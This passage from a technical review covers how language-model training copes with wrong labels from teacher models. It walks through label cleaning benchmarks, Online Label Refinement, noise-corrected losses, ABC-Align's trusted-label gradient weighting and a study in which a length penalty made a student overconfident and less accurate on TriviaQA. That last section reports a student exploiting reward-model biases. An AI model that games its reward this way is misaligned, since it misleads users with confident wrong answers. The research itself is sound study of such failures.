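Three of the four students improved more with the pool, but the gains stayed well below those from the original judge-labelled data. One reason may be that top-tier answers are always chosen and bottom-tier answers always rejected, so only the middle tier appears on both sides. If the three pairings of tiers are equally common, the average gap in any habit between chosen and rejected answers is two-thirds of the gap between the top and bottom tiers. For example, if the top tier uses bullet points in 80 per cent of answers and the bottom tier in 30 per cent, bullet points predict the label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if only the top and bottom tiers were paired.

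The gains were largest on IFEval, where the Qwen1.5 student went from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 9.11. But IFEval was also one of the tests used to set the tiers. The test questions did not leak into the training data, but the new ranking may have favored better teachers of instruction following. The experiment changed both the generators and the rule for choosing between them, so it can't separate the two effects.

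### Cleaning preference labels

Another approach is to find the mislabelled pairs and delete or reverse them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is a benchmark that compares 13 automatic methods of doing this under one protocol and tests whether their benefits hold across datasets. It evaluates each method by training models on the cleaned data and measuring how well they perform, because nobody knows which labels in the datasets are right, so the errors a method finds can't be counted.

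Developers ultimately care about the finished student's performance, but measuring it can hide a bias that the cleaning method shares with the judge. Suppose a cleaning method deletes every pair whose label conflicts with a reward model's scores, and the reward model favours long answers. The method will delete many pairs in which a short answer rightly won. If the judge that scores the finished student also favours length, the student's score may rise even though the data have become worse. Yeh and Li propose a partly verified benchmark, in which people have checked some of the labels, to measure the accuracy of cleaning directly.

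*Clean First, Align Later* addresses noisy and inconsistent human feedback. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to find, because if it repeats the same mistake, its labels are wrong but consistent.

### Replacing reference answers during training

The student's own outputs can help identify wrong labels in an answer key. Early in training, learning from correct labels can also make the student answer mislabelled problems correctly more often. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* builds on this with a method called Online Label Refinement (OLR).

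In each pass through the data, OLR records the student's most common answer to every question and the share of outputs that give it. After an initial period, it replaces the label with the current most common answer if that answer has also been the most frequent winner in past passes and the recorded share is rising fast enough. OLR measures the rise by fitting a straight line to the shares:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t}(s-\bar s)(p_s-\bar p)}{\sum_{s=1}^{t}(s-\bar s)^2}$$

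Here $p_s$ is the share in pass $s$, and $\bar s$ and $\bar p$ are averages. An initial period of five passes and a minimum slope of 0.05 gave the best results in most tests. Suppose the key to the problem about multiples of 2 and 5 is the teacher's answer, 7/10. In each of the first five passes, the student's most common answer is 3/5, which it gives in 3, 4, 4, 5 and then 6 of its eight outputs. The slope is 0.0875, which is above the minimum, so OLR changes the key to 3/5.

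The researchers tested OLR with the same student and the same inactive and active labels as in their experiment without it. The table shows how many points OLR added to the average scores.

| Share of labels wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | +5.8 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| 30% | +5.7 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +5.9 |
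| 50% | +8.8 | +6.4 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| 70% | +2.1 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +8.1 |
| 90% | +1.2 | +3.4 | +5.4 | +0.7 |

OLR helped in every case, although the gains vary so irregularly from row to row that chance probably accounts for some of the differences. With OLR and half the labels wrong and inactive, the student scored 44.9 in mathematics, slightly above its score without OLR when 10 per cent were wrong. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90 per cent of the answers OLR adopted were right. Dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 per cent.

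The existing labels were still useful in mathematics. With half of them wrong and active, OLR scored 41.9, while a method that ignored the labels and always rewarded the student's most common answer scored 36.9. In other subjects, ignoring the labels worked better, with a score of 57.7 against 53.9. A standard remedy from image classification, which trains only on examples with a low loss, did far worse, leaving the student at 18.1 in mathematics. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the outputs earned the same reward, so this method keeps the questions that teach the student least.

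OLR can fail because a student can also become more confident in a mistake. The paper's guarantee assumes that the right answer is more probable than its competitors. A wrong answer whose share rises steadily, as in the confirmation bias loop that Zhu and Kang describe, would satisfy both of OLR's conditions. If the wrong answer matches a wrong key, OLR does not correct the key. If the student applies the same faulty method to correctly labelled problems, OLR can replace the right answers with wrong ones.

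When 90 per cent of labels were wrong and active, even with OLR the student scored 25.1 in mathematics, barely above its 24.8 before training, and 26.5 in other subjects, down from 27.7. The active labels changed along with the student's mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well OLR works against a teacher's mistakes in a fixed answer key.

### Changing the algorithm

Noise-corrected losses leave the labels as they are but allow for the chance that any of them is wrong. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of preference labels, less than half, are reversed at random. The standard correction for a pair is

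$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the given label has a weight of 1.125 and its reverse has −0.125. The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss on the true label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive unbiased losses for training reward models, or running DPO, on noisy preference data without clean labels.

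As with wrong answer keys, correcting for the whole dataset's error rate doesn't fix errors that follow a pattern. A judge might label every pair correctly when the longer answer is better, but mislabel half the pairs where the shorter answer is better. If those pairs make up a fifth of the dataset, the overall error rate is 10 per cent. After the correction for that rate, the right and wrong labels on those pairs still cancel out, so the student can't learn when to prefer a short answer.

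Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to plain GRPO on mathematics problems where half of the labels were the student's own wrong answers. One algorithm, PGFC, corrects for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Others discard groups in which every output earns the same reward, or change how GRPO clips its updates. DAPO, for example, does both, and lets a token's probability rise by up to 28 per cent but fall by only 20 per cent before clipping takes effect.

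None of the five methods gained more than two points over plain GRPO on every test, and they scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. They also didn't solve more problems when allowed several attempts. How the methods work may explain these results. Discarding groups with equal rewards removes inactive labels, which weren't misleading the student, but leaves the active ones. Clipping limits the size of each update, but a wrong answer that matches the answer key still earns the reward.

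PGFC also failed on accidental human errors in database queries. It did not consistently improve on GRPO, did significantly worse with one large model, and left students 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected queries. These results are strong evidence against general claims that a better algorithm can make up for bad labels, but the experiments did not include a frontier model's wrong answers or stylistic biases in preference pairs.

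### Adding a few trusted labels

The correction in *Residual-as-Teacher* needed some trustworthy labels to measure the teacher's errors. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, combining a small set of examples that have both trusted and teacher labels with a much larger set that has only teacher labels.

At each training step, the method computes three gradients, which are the directions in which the data would change the student. Let $g_h$ be the average gradient from the $n$ trusted labels, $g_t$ the average from the teacher's labels on those same examples, and $G_t$ the average from its labels on $N$ other examples. The estimate is

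$$\hat g = g_t + a\,(g_h - g_t) + b\,(G_t - g_t)$$

The weight $a$ controls how much to correct for the measured difference between the trusted labels and the teacher's, and $b$ controls how much to rely on the larger sample of teacher labels. Earlier methods set $a$ to 1, which removes the teacher's bias on average but keeps all the noise of a small trusted sample. ABC-Align allows some bias in exchange for less noise.

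If $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias, the best weights when $N$ is very large are

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad b^* = 1 - a^* + a^*\frac{C}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad S = \sigma_h^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the variances of the gradients from a single trusted label and a single teacher label, and $C$ is the covariance of the two gradients on the same example. A large bias moves $a$ towards 1, while a small bias or a very small trusted sample moves it towards 0, where the teacher's labels dominate.

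For an example with a single adjustable number, take 50 trusted labels and 5,000 teacher labels, with $B = 0.1$, both variances equal to 1 and $C = 0.6$. Then $S$ is 0.64, $a^*$ is about 0.44 and $b^*$ about 0.82. If the trusted labels give an average gradient of 0.30, the teacher's labels on the same examples 0.45, and its labels on the others 0.40, the estimate is

$$0.45 + 0.44\,(0.30-0.45) + 0.82\,(0.40-0.45) \approx 0.34$$

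The next table gives the expected squared error of this estimate and its alternatives, from the paper's formula.

| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 0.020 |
| Best unbiased combination ($a=1$, $b=0.6$) | 0.013 |
| Teacher labels only | 0.010 |
| ABC-Align's weights | 0.006 |

More teacher labels would hardly improve the unbiased combination, because its error can't fall below $S/n$. In practice, nobody knows the bias or the variances, so the method adjusts its weights during training.

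In most of the experiments, Frankel and colleagues simulated the teacher by reversing correct labels at random. They also trained reward models on labels from real teachers, whose labels differed from people's mainly on matters such as verbosity and formatting. Training only on the 5 per cent of examples with trusted labels gave an accuracy of 66 per cent.

| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | All labels pooled | Unbiased combination | ABC-Align |
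|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher. In the last row, adding labels from a teacher that agrees with people only half the time raised accuracy by five points, which is puzzling because such labels carry no information about people's preferences. In theory, the method should rely mainly on the trusted labels when the teacher is this unreliable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training rather than from the teacher's knowledge.

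In a DPO test on UltraFeedback with 10 per cent of teacher labels reversed, a student trained using ABC-Align with 5 per cent trusted labels reached 72 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. A student trained with 30 per cent trusted labels and no teacher reached 68 per cent. The paper calls the trusted labels human, but UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so the test can't show whether ABC-Align removes errors that GPT-4 itself makes. In a GRPO test on arithmetic problems, where an automatic check supplied the trusted rewards and a noisy reward model supplied the rest, ABC-Align scored 72.1 per cent with 5 per cent trusted data. The unbiased combination scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

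### When one repair shifts the bias elsewhere

Removing a bias can make the student exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student by GRPO with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

They trained the student four times at each of three penalty settings, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the student's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice scores on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would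 have concluded that the penalty had worked.

Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence lowered accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning.

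An invented example shows how the shift can happen. A student gives long, careful answers 60 per cent of the time, short, careful ones 10 per cent and short, confident ones 30 per cent. The reward model adds one point for length and one for confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best model under this reward gives a 32 per cent share of confident answers. Removing the point for length raises that share to 54 per cent, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If the student had started with 10 per cent long, careful answers and 60 per cent short, careful ones, the same change would have raised the share only from 48 to 54 per cent.

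A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't predict whether a repair will work, because that depends on the student's starting habits. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repair with identical results on such a test can succeed with one student, shift the bias with another and reduce quality with a third. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual repair of reward models therefore still needs a test with students.

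The researchers also retested an existing method for removing length bias. Across AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But a student is rewarded for choosing between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the method left all four of the strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original.

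Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. They recommend testing each repaired reward model on at least two different students, either through a short training run or by using the reward model to pick the best of several outputs, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.
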